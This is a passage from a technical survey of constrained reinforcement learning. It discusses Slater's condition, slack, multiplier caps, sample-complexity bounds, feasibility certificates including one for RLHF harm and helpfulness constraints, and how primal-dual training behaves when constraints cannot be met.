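| 0.4 | 6 | 0 | None |
| 0.5 | No feasible policy | −0.1 | None |

Tightening the constraints by Δ thus uses up some of the slack ζ that keeps the multipliers bounded. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (Bai, Bedi and colleagues, 2021) requires Δ to be at most half the slack. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026), the bounds on regret and violation have the remaining slack, ζ − Δ, in their denominators.

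Estimation errors also use up slack, because the algorithm plans in a learned model, which can have less slack than the true one. Vaswani and colleagues choose Δ in proportion to ε(1 − γ)ζ and collect enough data that tightening and estimation error together use at most half the slack. Allowing for the loss of up to half the slack roughly doubles the multiplier bound, to 200/ζ for γ = 0.99.

Other proofs need far more slack. The algorithm in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Average Reward Objective* (2024) plans in a model drawn at random from those that fit the data. To ensure that the drawn model has slack δ, the proof requires the true model to have slack δ + Γ, where Γ shrinks only like T^(−1/6) over T steps, up to a logarithmic factor. With two states, two actions and a mixing time of one step, Γ must be about 8 for a run of a million steps. If average costs lie between −1 and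 1 and the threshold is 0, no policy has slack above 1, so the guarantee does not apply.

Bai and colleagues tested tightening on a simulated queue with room for five customers. The agent chose the service speed and the arrival rate, and each choice had its own constraint. With tightening, the average constraint values over 200 runs were within their limits, and the reward was similar to the reward without tightening. Their theorem guarantees zero violation only on average over training runs, so the policy from a single run may still exceed a limit. Vaswani and colleagues give a stronger guarantee, which holds with high probability for the policy from each run.

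### Multiplier caps based on the wrong slack

Many algorithms keep the multiplier within an interval and use an assumed slack to set the upper end, called the multiplier cap. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024), which covers policies such as neural networks, sets the cap to 2/((1 − γ)ζ), the same formula that Zeng and colleagues use. For γ = 0.99, the cap is 200/ζ.

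In the two-action example with a slack of 0.1, the optimal multiplier is 500 and the correct cap is 2,000. If the designer believes the slack is 0.5, they set the cap at only 400. Even at this cap, the Lagrangian is 60 for the risky action and 40 for the safe one, so the agent always takes the risky action. Its cost stays 0.1 above the threshold, even with more data or more iterations.

The cap U must also lie some way above the optimal multiplier λ*, because the violation bound of Vaswani and colleagues after T iterations is proportional to

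U / ((U − λ*)√T).

With an assumed slack of 0.39, the cap is about 513 and the ratio U/(U − λ*) is 40, whereas the ratio is 1.3 with the correct cap. Reaching the same violation bound therefore takes about 900 times as many iterations.

Underestimating the slack is safer but slower. If the designer assumes a slack of 0.01, the cap U is 20,000. Violation is no harder to control, but the bound on lost return is proportional to U/√T, so reaching the same bound takes 100 times as many iterations. A method that also tightens the constraint must solve the problem more precisely when the assumed slack is smaller, so the number of iterations in the zero-violation theorem of Vaswani and colleagues grows like 1/ζ⁴. These iterations require computation on the learned model but no new samples.

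If an algorithm sets Δ in proportion to the slack, overestimating the slack also makes Δ too large. This lowers the return, and if Δ exceeds the true slack, no policy can meet the tightened threshold.

### Several constraints, average rewards and online learning

Results from 2025 and 2026 extend these rates to other settings. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) covers discounted problems with k constraints, and *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) covers long-run averages. Liu and colleagues study online learning, where the agent has no simulator and must learn from complete episodes of H steps.

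| Setting | Violation up to ε allowed | No violation allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted, one constraint (Vaswani and colleagues) | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Discounted, k constraints (Buckley and colleagues) | kSA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | k³SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ζ²) |
| Long-run average (Wei and colleagues) | SAW/ε² | SAW/(ε²ζ²) |
| Online, in episodes (Liu and colleagues) | SAH³/ε² | SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

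With one constraint, the ratio of the two rates is (cost range / slack)². The range is 1/(1 − γ) for discounted costs, 1 for average costs and H for episodic costs. In all three settings, a slack of 10% of the range multiplies the data requirement by 100.

The zero-violation rate grows with the cube of the number of constraints, so five constraints multiply it by 125. This cubic factor may be an artefact of the proof. Buckley and colleagues point out that the earlier bound of Bai and colleagues grows only linearly with the number of constraints, although it depends more strongly on 1/(1 − γ). An extra constraint can also raise the requirement by reducing the slack, which it can never increase.

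In the average-reward rates, W is the sum of two bounds. One limits how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost relative to the long-run average, and the other limits the expected time until the agent reaches the states it keeps revisiting. The upper bounds also assume a limit on the variance of discounted values under every policy. Wei and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for algorithms that sample every state-action pair equally often. For algorithms that choose where to sample, their lower bound includes only the first term in W.

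The online result matches the simulator rates, even though the agent cannot choose which states to sample. The simulator lower bound also applies online because a simulator can generate whole episodes, so an online algorithm that beat the bound would also beat it when run on a simulator. The zero-violation guarantee applies only to the final policy, a mixture of all the policies used in training, so individual training episodes may exceed the threshold.

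*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) extends the analysis to large state spaces described by a limited number of features. It studies the same two goals and again uses the slack to measure a problem's difficulty.

### Estimating the slack

Most of these algorithms need the slack, or a positive lower bound on it, as an input. With one constraint, the slack is the threshold minus the lowest achievable expected cost, so a learner can estimate it by ignoring the reward and minimising the cost.

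Vaswani and colleagues estimate the slack in rounds. The first round estimates the lowest cost to within 1/(1 − γ), and each later round halves the permitted error. The procedure stops when the estimated slack is at least nine times the permitted error. With γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.1, it stops by the fifteenth round, when the permitted error is about 0.006. Each round takes about four times as many samples as the one before, so the last round accounts for most of the total. If the slack is zero, the procedure may never stop.

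With high probability, the estimate is within 20% of the true slack after about 1/((1 − γ)³ζ²) samples per state-action pair. For γ = 0.99, this is about 10,000 samples for a slack of 10 and 100 million for a slack of 0.1. For ε = 1, learning a zero-violation policy takes about 10,000 times as many samples, so estimating the slack first adds little to the total. A 20% overestimate is harmless here because the cap is at least twice the bound on the multiplier in the learned model.

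Estimating the slack takes much more data without a simulator. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) gives an online procedure that, with high probability, does not overestimate the slack ζ. It needs at most a constant divided by ζ⁴ episodes, so the bound is 10,000 times higher when the slack is ten times smaller. For episodes of 10 steps, a slack of 1 and a failure parameter of 0.05, the bound exceeds nine billion episodes even if the constants from the underlying learning algorithms are set to zero. Because the bound does not depend on how long learning continues afterwards, the total positive violation can still stay below a constant.

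Buckley and colleagues say that the slack is hard to estimate, but that any positive lower bound works if the learner collects more samples. If the designer has a safe policy, its margin is such a bound. With discounted costs between 0 and 100, measuring a margin of 0.1 to within 0.05 takes the 7.4 million episodes calculated earlier from Hoeffding's inequality, but measuring a margin of 10 to within 5 takes only about 740.

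## Whether deployed systems have a strictly feasible policy, and how to check

Papers that assume Slater's condition usually justify it in one sentence. *Faster Algorithm and Sharper Analysis for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Li, Guan and colleagues, 2021) calls it "easy to satisfy in practice" because designers usually have a policy that meets every constraint strictly. Chen and colleagues write that it "holds trivially" for many practical problems. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* says that a strictly safe policy is often available, such as a rule-based driving controller that puts collision avoidance first and enforces strict speed limits. All three claims are judgements about typical applications rather than measurements.

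When a deployed system has a strictly feasible policy, the usual reason is that it has a safe fallback. A robot can stop, a server can turn customers away, a language model can refuse, and a new controller can hand control back to the old one. The fallback's smallest margin across all constraints is a lower bound on the slack, so Slater's condition holds if the fallback stays strictly below every threshold. If the fallback breaks a constraint or meets one with no margin, the condition holds only if some other policy is strictly feasible.

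| Setting | Usual fallback | When some policy is strictly feasible |
|---|---|---|
| Spending or energy budget | Spend nothing | The budget exceeds any unavoidable use |
| Ground robot with a collision limit | Stop | Stopping is safe enough |
| Aircraft or patients | No passive one | Some active policy beats the threshold |
| Service target | None, since turning customers away breaks the target | Capacity exceeds what the target requires |
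| Budget with minimum coverage | None | The cheapest sufficient coverage costs less than the budget |
| Harm limit with a helpfulness floor | None, since refusing breaks the floor | The model separates harmful from harmless requests well enough |
| Non-negative cost with threshold zero | Any | Never |

### Where doing nothing is safe

A strictly feasible policy is easiest to find when the constraint is a budget. In the inventory problem that Chen and colleagues study, ordering nothing leaves the whole budget unspent. Their scheduling problem limits how many customers each pool of servers can take, and assigning nobody satisfies that limit too. But the objective in the scheduling problem also penalises keeping customers waiting. If a manager made waiting a constraint instead, assigning nobody would be the worst possible policy for meeting it. Whether Slater's condition is trivial can therefore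 depend on which quantities the designer constrains rather than optimises.

The delivery robot shows the same effect. When parked, it has no collisions and a slack of 0.6. If the hospital also requires a minimum number of deliveries per shift, the parked robot fails that constraint. With a minimum of 7, taking the lobby route on 37.5% of shifts gives 7.5 deliveries and 0.5 collisions, which satisfies both constraints with slack. With a minimum of 8, only the coin-flip policy is feasible, and its slack is zero. With a minimum of 9, no policy is feasible.

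Stopping isn't always safe. A car that stops in a motorway lane may be hit, and the cost function has to count that collision. Being able to stop safely from every state the car might reach is a separate and stricter requirement.

### Where doing nothing is unsafe

The wireless drone networks of Peng and colleagues must stay within energy budgets, maintain a minimum long-run throughput, limit connection failures and keep a minimum distance between drones. A swarm that switches off saves energy but violates the throughput and connection constraints. Transmitting more helps meet those constraints but drains the batteries. Neither extreme satisfies every constraint, so strict feasibility depends on the values of the limits.

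Medicine has the same difficulty. Suppose 10% of untreated patients have a serious complication and the best available treatment lowers this to 6%. Withholding treatment would violate a threshold of 8%, 6% or 5%. The best treatment meets the 8% threshold with two percentage points of slack and the 6% threshold with none, and no policy meets the 5% threshold.

Designers often set the threshold at the old controller's current cost, so that the new system is "no worse". The old controller then meets the constraint with no margin, so it can't serve as the strictly feasible policy. Slater's condition holds only if a safer policy exists, which may be what the designers are trying to find out. Setting the threshold slightly above the current cost restores the margin, but it also permits the new system to be slightly less safe.

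Overload can make a service target impossible to meet. Suppose a clinic can handle 10 requests an hour and may turn away at most 10% of them. At 11 requests an hour it must turn away at least 9.1%, which leaves a slack of at most 0.9 percentage points. At 12 requests an hour it must turn away at least 16.7%, so no scheduling policy can meet the target.

### Constraints that can each be met alone

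Slater's condition requires one policy that satisfies all the constraints at once. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) studies programmes that must stay within a budget and also treat a minimum share of the population. It separates the assumption that some policy meets both requirements from the assumption that some policy meets both strictly.

Suppose half the population costs 10 per person to treat and the other half costs 30, and the programme must treat at least 60% of people. The cheapest way is to treat all of the first half and a fifth of the second, which costs 8 per person in the population. With a budget of 10 per person, strictly feasible policies exist. With a budget of 8, exactly one policy is feasible, and it is not strictly feasible. With a budget of 7, no policy is feasible, although treating nobody meets the budget and treating everybody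 meets the coverage requirement.

### A zero threshold on a cost that is never negative

A hospital might reasonably ask for no collisions, which sets the threshold d to 0. The number of collisions is never negative, so no policy can have a cost C(π) strictly below d. Even a robot that never collides has a cost of 0 and therefore no slack. Slater's condition fails however safe the system is. The same happens whenever the threshold equals the lowest value that the cost can take.

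In a finite problem the duality gap is still zero, but the bound on the multiplier no longer applies. Constraint tightening is also impossible, because no policy can have a cost below zero. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) proves that without Slater's condition a learner cannot ensure zero violation in general. The proof uses a worst-case problem with no reward, in which satisfying the constraint means working out a hidden binary setting for each of many states. However, a designer who already knows a policy with zero collisions can deploy it.

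The obvious repair is a small positive threshold, but this replaces a ban on collisions with a limit on their expected number. With d = 0.001 per shift, the hospital accepts one expected collision in 1,000 shifts. A fleet of 500 robots that each work two shifts a day may then have one collision a day on average. If riskier routes earn more reward, the optimal policy uses the whole allowance.

The slack is also at most 0.001. If 0.001 is a threshold on discounted cost and γ = 0.99, the rates of Vaswani and colleagues imply that, in the worst case, guaranteeing zero violation takes about ten billion times as many samples as allowing small violations.

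When a constraint's limit really is zero, designers can remove that constraint from the learning problem. Peng and colleagues use a fixed control layer beneath the learned policy to avoid collisions, and use learning for other constraints such as the energy budget.

Equality constraints cause a similar problem. The same networks require each channel to go to exactly one user. If a designer writes this as two inequalities, their margins are negatives of each other, so they can't both be positive and no policy is strictly feasible. The designer can avoid this by restricting the action set to valid assignments.

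A zero threshold does not rule out a strictly feasible policy if the cost can be negative. In *Autobidders with Budget and ROI Constraints* (2023), an advertiser bids in repeated auctions and must receive a minimum return on its spending. Suppose each auction is worth 1 and the total value won must be at least twice the total price paid. The cost of a win is then twice the price minus 1, and the threshold is 0. At a price of 1/4, each win has a cost of −0.5 and creates slack. If the highest rival bid is always 3/4, each win has a cost of at least 0.5, so the only feasible policy loses every auction and has zero slack. Bidding 1/2 satisfies the constraint in both cases, but the amount of slack depends on the rivals' bids.

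*Online Bidding Algorithms for Return-on-Spend Constrained Advertisers* (2022) uses slack of this kind to remove violations. The advertiser first bids its true value, which builds up a surplus whenever the price is lower, and then switches to an algorithm whose total violation has a known limit. If the average surplus is 0.1 per auction, about 500 auctions would build enough to offset a later violation of 50.

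### Wrong thresholds and later changes

An operator can remove slack by entering a per-step limit as the threshold on discounted cost. Suppose the operator accepts an average of 0.01 collisions per step. For γ = 0.99, the matching discounted threshold is 0.01/(1 − γ) = 1. Entering 0.01 instead makes the constraint 100 times stricter and may make it impossible to satisfy. Peng and colleagues build the conversion into their penalty, which compares each step's cost with (1 − γ)d, where d is the discounted threshold. A threshold that is far too loose is harder to notice because it passes every feasibility check.

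Sometimes the threshold itself is uncertain. *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment* (2025) uses a pessimistic threshold, which is the lowest plausible one when the constraint is a limit on cost. A policy whose cost is strictly below it also satisfies every other plausible threshold. The service corridor, with 0.2 expected collisions, has a margin of at least 0.1 if the true threshold is between 0.3 and 0.6.

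Slack can also disappear after deployment. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) considers costs that vary with an outside parameter. If the parameter changes the cost of each step by at most δ, a policy's discounted cost changes by at most δ/(1 − γ), so a policy with a margin larger than this stays strictly feasible as the parameter varies. With γ = 0.99, a change of 0.001 per step can use up a margin of 0.1.

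*Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints* (2022) analyses constraint violation when rewards and constraints change between episodes. It assumes a uniform Slater condition, with the same minimum margin in every episode. If each day at the clinic is an episode, one day with 12 requests an hour breaks this assumption. Changes in the environment's transition probabilities also matter. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) requires strict feasibility under all the transition models it considers, and notes that the worst of them would typically leave a smaller margin.

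### Language models: refusal and limited policies

A language model that refuses every request does no harm through its answers, so it strictly satisfies any positive limit on harm. Suppose 10% of requests are harmful. Answering a harmful request scores 1 on harm, and answering a harmless one scores 1 on helpfulness. The operator wants expected harm of at most 0.02 and expected helpfulness of at least 0.5. (In cost form, the second constraint has a cost of minus the helpfulness and a threshold of −0.5.) The refusing model has a margin of 0.02 on harm, but its helpfulness is 0, which is 0.5 below the minimum.

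A model that refuses only the harmful requests has a harm of 0 and a helpfulness of 0.9, so it is strictly feasible. But suppose the model cannot tell harmful requests from harmless ones and answers a fraction q of all requests. The harm limit then requires q ≤ 0.2 and the helpfulness floor requires q ≥ 0.56, so no q satisfies both. Slater's condition therefore holds over the set of all policies but fails over the set that this model can represent.

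Papers do not always distinguish between these two sets of policies. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says that a parametrised policy may not be fully sufficient in large problems, but then assumes strict feasibility. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* assumes that some policy exceeds every lower bound by the same positive margin. It also notes that goals such as helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict, and that a neural network may be unable to reach the ideal optimum.

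Expected harm also depends on the share of requests that are harmful. If that share is 10% and the model mistakenly answers a tenth of the harmful requests, its expected harm is 0.01. If the share doubles to 20%, expected harm rises to 0.02, which leaves no margin. Chittepu and colleagues warn that their method, which sets the multiplier using a small set of prompts, may be sensitive to a mismatch between these prompts and those in deployment.

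### Preference data fix no zero point

Unlike the harm and helpfulness in this example, learned scores have no natural units. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 1 and −1 therefore fit the same preference data as scores of −3 and −5, since both pairs imply an 88% preference for the first response. If the constraint requires an average score of at least 0, a policy can satisfy it with a margin of 1 under the first pair but cannot satisfy it under the second.

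Latham and Moharrami (2026) note in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that adding any number b(x) to the scores of all responses to prompt x leaves every comparison unchanged but shifts the expected score. An absolute threshold is therefore meaningful only with a calibrated score, and comparisons alone cannot show whether it is strictly feasible.

One alternative is to require an improvement over the original model π₀. In cost form, the constraint is

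C(π) − C(π₀) ≤ −Δ,

where Δ is the required improvement. Both policies face the same prompts, so the offsets b(x) cancel. This is a different requirement, though. It limits harm relative to the original model, which may itself be too harmful. With Δ = 0 the original model meets the constraint exactly, so strict feasibility requires at least some possible improvement.

Latham and Moharrami set their threshold similarly in an experiment on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate judgements of which response is safer and which is more helpful. They maximised the learned safety score and required the average helpfulness score to rise by 70% of the largest increase possible with two candidate responses per prompt. This guarantees slack by construction, because always choosing the more helpful response exceeds the threshold by the remaining 30%, here about 0.10. The resulting policy fell 0.0006 short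 of the threshold on the training data and met it on the test data. It also improved the average safety score from −1.90 to −1.60. Latham and Moharrami point out that these scores are learned, so meeting the threshold does not show that the policy meets a requirement on people's actual welfare.

### Minimising the worst excess cost

The algorithm determines what a designer has to check. Yu and colleagues assume that the learner knows the size of the margin but not the policy that achieves it. The main algorithms in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* need a strictly safe policy and its costs, because they must avoid violations from the first episode. If the learner knows neither, an extra phase can find such a policy, but the total violation during learning becomes a constant instead of zero.

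The most direct check is a first-phase problem, which ignores the reward and looks for the policy whose worst constraint is as good as possible:

minimise t over π and t, subject to Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ ≤ t for every i.

The smallest t is minus the slack, −ζ. If it is negative, a strictly feasible policy exists, and the minimization also finds one. If it is zero, the constraints can only just be met. If it is positive, every policy exceeds the limit on some constraint by at least that amount. If the constraints have different units, the designer should first divide each by a tolerance that makes them comparable. This changes the size of the slack but not its sign.

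With finitely many states and actions and known transition probabilities, this problem is a linear program over occupancy measures with one extra variable. It always has a solution because a large enough t satisfies every constraint.

Duality provides a way to prove infeasibility. For any non-negative weights wᵢ that sum to 1,

ζ ≤ max Σᵢ wᵢ (dᵢ − Cᵢ(π)),

where the maximum is over all policies. The right-hand side is an ordinary problem without constraints. In the example of the model that cannot recognise harmful requests, the best choice is q = 0.52, where both constraints fail by 0.032. With weights of 0.9 on harm and 0.1 on helpfulness, the weighted margin is −0.032 for every q, which proves that no choice of q does better.

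Training a neural network that strictly satisfies every constraint shows that a strictly feasible policy exists, but failing to find one doesn't show that none exists, because training may have got stuck. Proving infeasibility requires an upper bound on the weighted margin of every policy, which ordinary training does not provide.

### Testing a known safe policy

If there is already a candidate, the designer can run it and measure its costs. Suppose n independent episodes give an average cost Ĉᵢ for constraint i, and the cost of an episode lies between 0 and bᵢ. By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ all k constraints satisfy

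Cᵢ(π) ≤ Ĉᵢ + bᵢ √( ln(k/δ) / (2n) ).

If every right-hand side is below its threshold, the policy is strictly feasible, and the smallest difference is a margin that algorithms can use.

Suppose the delivery robot averages 0.2 collisions per shift in the service corridor and can have at most 5 in any one shift. With one constraint and δ = 0.05, a test of 1,000 shifts gives an upper limit of 0.39, which certifies a margin of 0.21 below the threshold of 0.6. With the same average after only 100 shifts, the upper limit is 0.81, which is above the threshold, so the test is inconclusive.

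Very small thresholds take longer to check. If each shift has either one collision or none, it takes about 3,000 shifts without a collision to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001. The test must use uncapped costs and episodes of the same length as in deployment. If a first-phase search produced the policy, the designer should evaluate it on new episodes, because the search favours policies that happened to do well on the episodes it used.

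Testing a policy that has never run before may be dangerous. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no policy can be certified as safe without prior knowledge of the dynamics. They assume a starting policy that keeps its expected cost below the threshold by a fixed margin under every dynamics model consistent with that knowledge. The knowledge can come from old data or a simulator, but the designer must know a limit on how far either may differ from reality, so low cost in the simulator alone is not enough.

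### Latham and Moharrami's certificate

When people's comparisons define the cost, nobody can count violations directly. Latham and Moharrami derive a certificate for this case. They assume that the true score is linear in fixed numerical features of each prompt and response, and estimate it from the comparisons. For each prompt, a test policy π̃ picks the response with the lowest estimated cost. No policy has a lower estimated cost overall, so it is the natural candidate. In cost form, the certified slack is

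ρ = d − Ĉ(π̃) − b(π̃),

where Ĉ(π̃) is the test policy's estimated expected cost and b(π̃) is an allowance for estimation error. If ρ is positive, Slater's condition holds with slack ρ, with high probability over the comparison data.

The allowance is

b(π̃) = β √( φ̄ᵀ V⁻¹ φ̄ ).

Here φ̄ is the average feature vector of the chosen responses, and V measures how much the compared responses differed in each feature. The factor β grows with the required confidence and shrinks roughly as 1/√N, where N is the number of comparisons. The allowance is large when the chosen responses rely on features that differed little between the compared responses.

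For example, suppose there are two features that don't interact, with V equal to 0.5 for the first and 0.02 for the second. Let β be 0.1, the threshold be 0 and the estimated cost be −0.3.

| Average features | Comparisons | Allowance b | Certified slack ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.1) | N | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| (0.6, 0.5) | N | 0.36 | None (−0.06) |
| (0.6, 0.5) | 4N | 0.18 | 0.12 |

If ρ is negative, the data cannot confirm that the constraint is feasible, but it may still be. A more cautious version of Latham and Moharrami's training algorithm subtracts a uniform error allowance from the threshold and searches for a policy that still meets the constraint with a positive margin. If it cannot certify one when it needs to, it stops and reports that it could not, instead of returning an unverified policy. With several constraints, a single policy has to pass the check for all of them, so picking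 the best response for one constraint is no longer enough.

The certificate can require a very large amount of data. The basic formula for β includes a factor of about exp(2B), where B is an upper limit on the size of the score's parameters. In the PKU-SafeRLHF experiment, the fitted parameters had a size of about 116, which makes this factor about 10¹⁰⁰, so the formula could not certify the estimated margin of 0.10 with any realistic amount of data. Latham and Moharrami also derive a refined version of β.

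The certificate also leaves the calibration problem unsolved. The assumed linear form sets the zero point by ruling out offsets that comparisons cannot detect, so someone still has to justify the threshold on that scale. The error bound does not automatically cover neural reward models trained end to end, but a certificate of the same form works for them if the designer can supply a valid limit on their error, including any error that more comparisons would not remove.

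## What training does when the constraints cannot be met

A primal-dual algorithm has no built-in check for infeasible constraints, so training continues. The multipliers grow, the task reward loses its influence on the policy, and the learning curves can resemble those of slow learning or a badly tuned step size.

### Steady growth of the multiplier

With one constraint and negative slack ζ, every policy exceeds the threshold by at least |ζ|. Each multiplier step then adds at least η|ζ|, so after K updates

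λ_K ≥ λ₀ + ηK|ζ|.

In the fast/slow example with a threshold of 0.1, slow has the lowest cost, 0.2, so the shortfall is 0.1. Suppose λ starts at zero, η is 0.01 and the policy step is exact. The agent chooses fast for the first 139 updates, and λ rises by 0.009 per update until it passes 1.25. The agent then switches permanently to slow, and λ rises by 0.001 per update. It reaches about 11 after 10,000 updates and about 101 after 100,000.

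With several constraints, some multipliers may stay at zero, but a weighted sum of them must grow. If some weights wᵢ make Σᵢ wᵢ(Cᵢ(π) − dᵢ) ≥ |ζ| for every policy π, which proves that the constraints are infeasible, then Σᵢ wᵢλᵢ rises by at least η|ζ| per update. For the language model that cannot recognise harmful requests, the sum with weights 0.9 and 0.1 rises by at least 0.032η per update.

*Infeasibility detection with primal-dual hybrid gradient for large-scale linear programming* (Applegate, Díaz and colleagues, 2021) analyses this growth for a method that alternates between updating a linear program's variables and its multipliers. If the program is infeasible but its dual is feasible, the variables converge while the multipliers grow in proportion to the number of iterations. Every infeasible finite CMDP is in this case because its dual is always feasible. The direction in which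 the multipliers grow also provides weights that prove infeasibility.

They recommend estimating this direction both from the latest change in the multipliers and from the multipliers divided by the number of iterations. In the fast/slow example, dividing λ by ηK gives an estimated shortfall of 0.21 after 1,000 updates and 0.11 after 10,000. The latest change divided by η gives exactly 0.1 as soon as the agent has switched to slow. Applegate and colleagues similarly found that the latest change is more accurate once the set of active constraints has settled, but settling can take a long time.

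Even temporary infeasibility has a lasting effect. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) describes the multiplier update as integral control, which responds to the sum of past errors. Suppose an operator notices after 10,000 updates that the threshold of 0.1 cannot be met, and raises it to 0.5. The agent still plays slow, and the cost of slow is now 0.3 below the threshold, so λ falls by only 0.003 per update. The agent takes about 3,300 more updates to return to playing fast.

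### The penalised reward loses its bound

If rewards and costs are at most B in absolute value, the penalised reward r − λc is at most B(1 + λ) in absolute value. When no policy is feasible, Slater's condition fails and λ grows without limit, so the penalised reward that the policy step uses no longer has a fixed bound.

When rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 11.1, the penalised reward ranges from −11.1 to 1. This range is 12.1 times as wide as at the start of training, so Hoeffding's inequality requires about 146 times as many samples for the same accuracy. With γ = 0.99, the discounted values the agent's network must learn can be as low as −1,110. A step size that worked early in training may now be far too large.

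Dividing the penalised reward by 1 + λ restores the bound but reduces the weight on the task reward to 1/(1 + λ), which is about 8% at λ = 11.1 and 1% at λ = 101. An exact solver could still choose the highest-reward policy among those with the lowest cost, but a learner with noisy estimates may not be able to. Suppose the slow action has two versions with equal cost, and one earns 0.1 more reward. At λ = 101, rescaling shrinks this difference to about 0.001, so an estimation error of 0.01 can hide it.

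### What a cap hides

A cap on the multiplier stops this growth. With a cap of 10, λ reaches it after about 8,900 updates and stays there. The algorithm then maximises R(π) − 10C(π), and the threshold no longer affects the policy, so thresholds of 0.1 and 0.01 would lead to the same behaviour. The multiplier, the return and the cost are all constant at this point, which looks like successful convergence.

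The size of the cap determines how much avoidable cost remains. Let π̲ be the policy with the lowest cost. At a cap of Λ, the best policy π for the penalised reward satisfies

C(π) − d ≤ |ζ| + (R(π) − R(π̲))/Λ.

Yu and colleagues use the same argument to bound violations when slack is positive. In the fast/slow example, a cap of 10 limits the violation to at most 0.2, and the actual violation is 0.1, which is unavoidable. With a cap of 1, the agent always plays fast and exceeds the threshold by 0.9. Yu and colleagues also point out that if a method fully optimises the multiplier for a fixed policy, the multiplier jumps to the cap whenever the cost exceeds the threshold. On an infeasible problem, such a method keeps the multiplier at the cap from the first update.

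A multiplier at its cap is therefore a warning sign if the violation continues. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that while the cap is inactive, the average measured cost over N updates can exceed the threshold by at most an amount proportional to 1/N. The proof does not require the policy to converge. For the ordinary update starting from zero, this bound is Λ/(ηN). With Λ = 10 and η = 0.01, an average excess of 0.1 cannot last beyond 10,000 updates without λ reaching the cap. If it seems to last longer while λ stays below the cap, the multiplier update is probably not receiving the same cost that the operator is measuring.

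### An early experiment with unsolvable thresholds

In *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020), Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues at DeepMind deliberately included constraints that agents could not satisfy. They used four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and walking with a two-legged walker, a four-legged robot and a humanoid. They created both solvable and unsolvable versions by varying the cost thresholds and a "safety coefficient" that controls how often violations occur. Each agent trained for 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and the team averaged results over 8 random seeds.

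All seven agents used the D4PG learning algorithm. One ignored the constraint, one learned its multiplier by the usual update, and four used fixed multipliers. The seventh, MetaL, learned both the multiplier and the step size of its update. The score in the last column is the return minus 1,000 times the excess cost.

| Method | Return | Excess cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 927.66 | 0.49 | 432.70 |
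| Learned multiplier | 648.42 | 0.17 | 478.60 |
| MetaL | 921.16 | 0.24 | 677.93 |
| Fixed multiplier 0.1 | 906.76 | 0.27 | 641.41 |
| Fixed multiplier 1 | 684.30 | 0.17 | 511.70 |
| Fixed multiplier 10 | 385.42 | 0.18 | 208.57 |
| Fixed multiplier 100 | 314.93 | 0.20 | 118.50 |

These averages include both solvable and unsolvable tasks, so they do not isolate the effect of infeasibility. But they show that a heavier penalty does not always improve safety. Raising the fixed multiplier from 1 to 100 cut the return by more than half and slightly increased the excess cost, possibly because the large penalties made the agent's value estimates less accurate.

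MetaL multiplies the usual step size for λ by exp(α), and adjusts α during training to reduce the prediction error of the agent's value network on held-out experience. Calian and colleagues compared a solvable and an unsolvable setting on the pole task with a threshold of 0.115. In the solvable setting, α rose while violations were large, which sped up the search for λ, and the step size dropped once the agent met the constraint. In the unsolvable setting, α fell, so exp(α) quickly approached zero and λ stopped changing. The agent then optimised its return under an almost fixed penalty and kept a reasonable return, while the return of the agent with the ordinary learned multiplier collapsed.

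The value at which λ stops changing depends on the value network's prediction error, and nobody has chosen it as the right penalty for a violation. The ranking also depends on the weight of 1,000, which Calian and colleagues chose so that return and constraint satisfaction would count about equally. By the figures in the table, MetaL scores best for weights between about 26 and 3,350. Ignoring the constraint scores best below that range, the fixed multiplier of 1 scores best between about 3,350 and 12,900, and the ordinary learned multiplier scores best above that.

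### Recent tests at a threshold of zero

More recent experiments mostly use very tight thresholds instead of provably impossible ones. Researchers had commonly allowed a cost of 25 per episode in the Safety Gym benchmark. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) lowered this limit to zero and found that Lagrangian methods could no longer reach a reasonable reward, a failure it attributes to unstable training.

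In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) ran a larger test on the successor benchmark, Safety Gymnasium. They trained ten existing methods and their own on seven tasks with a threshold of zero, for 20 million steps with five seeds each. The table shows two of the tasks. In Point Goal, a robot must reach targets while avoiding hazards. In Hopper Velocity, a one-legged robot must move forward within a speed limit.

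| Method | Point Goal: reward | Point Goal: cost | Point Goal: episodes without violation | Hopper: reward | Hopper: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 2.8 | 42 | 47% | 890 | 2.9 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.11 | 17 | 79% | 160 | 2.1 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 86% | 880 | 0.0 |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 88% | 4.2 | 0.00001 |
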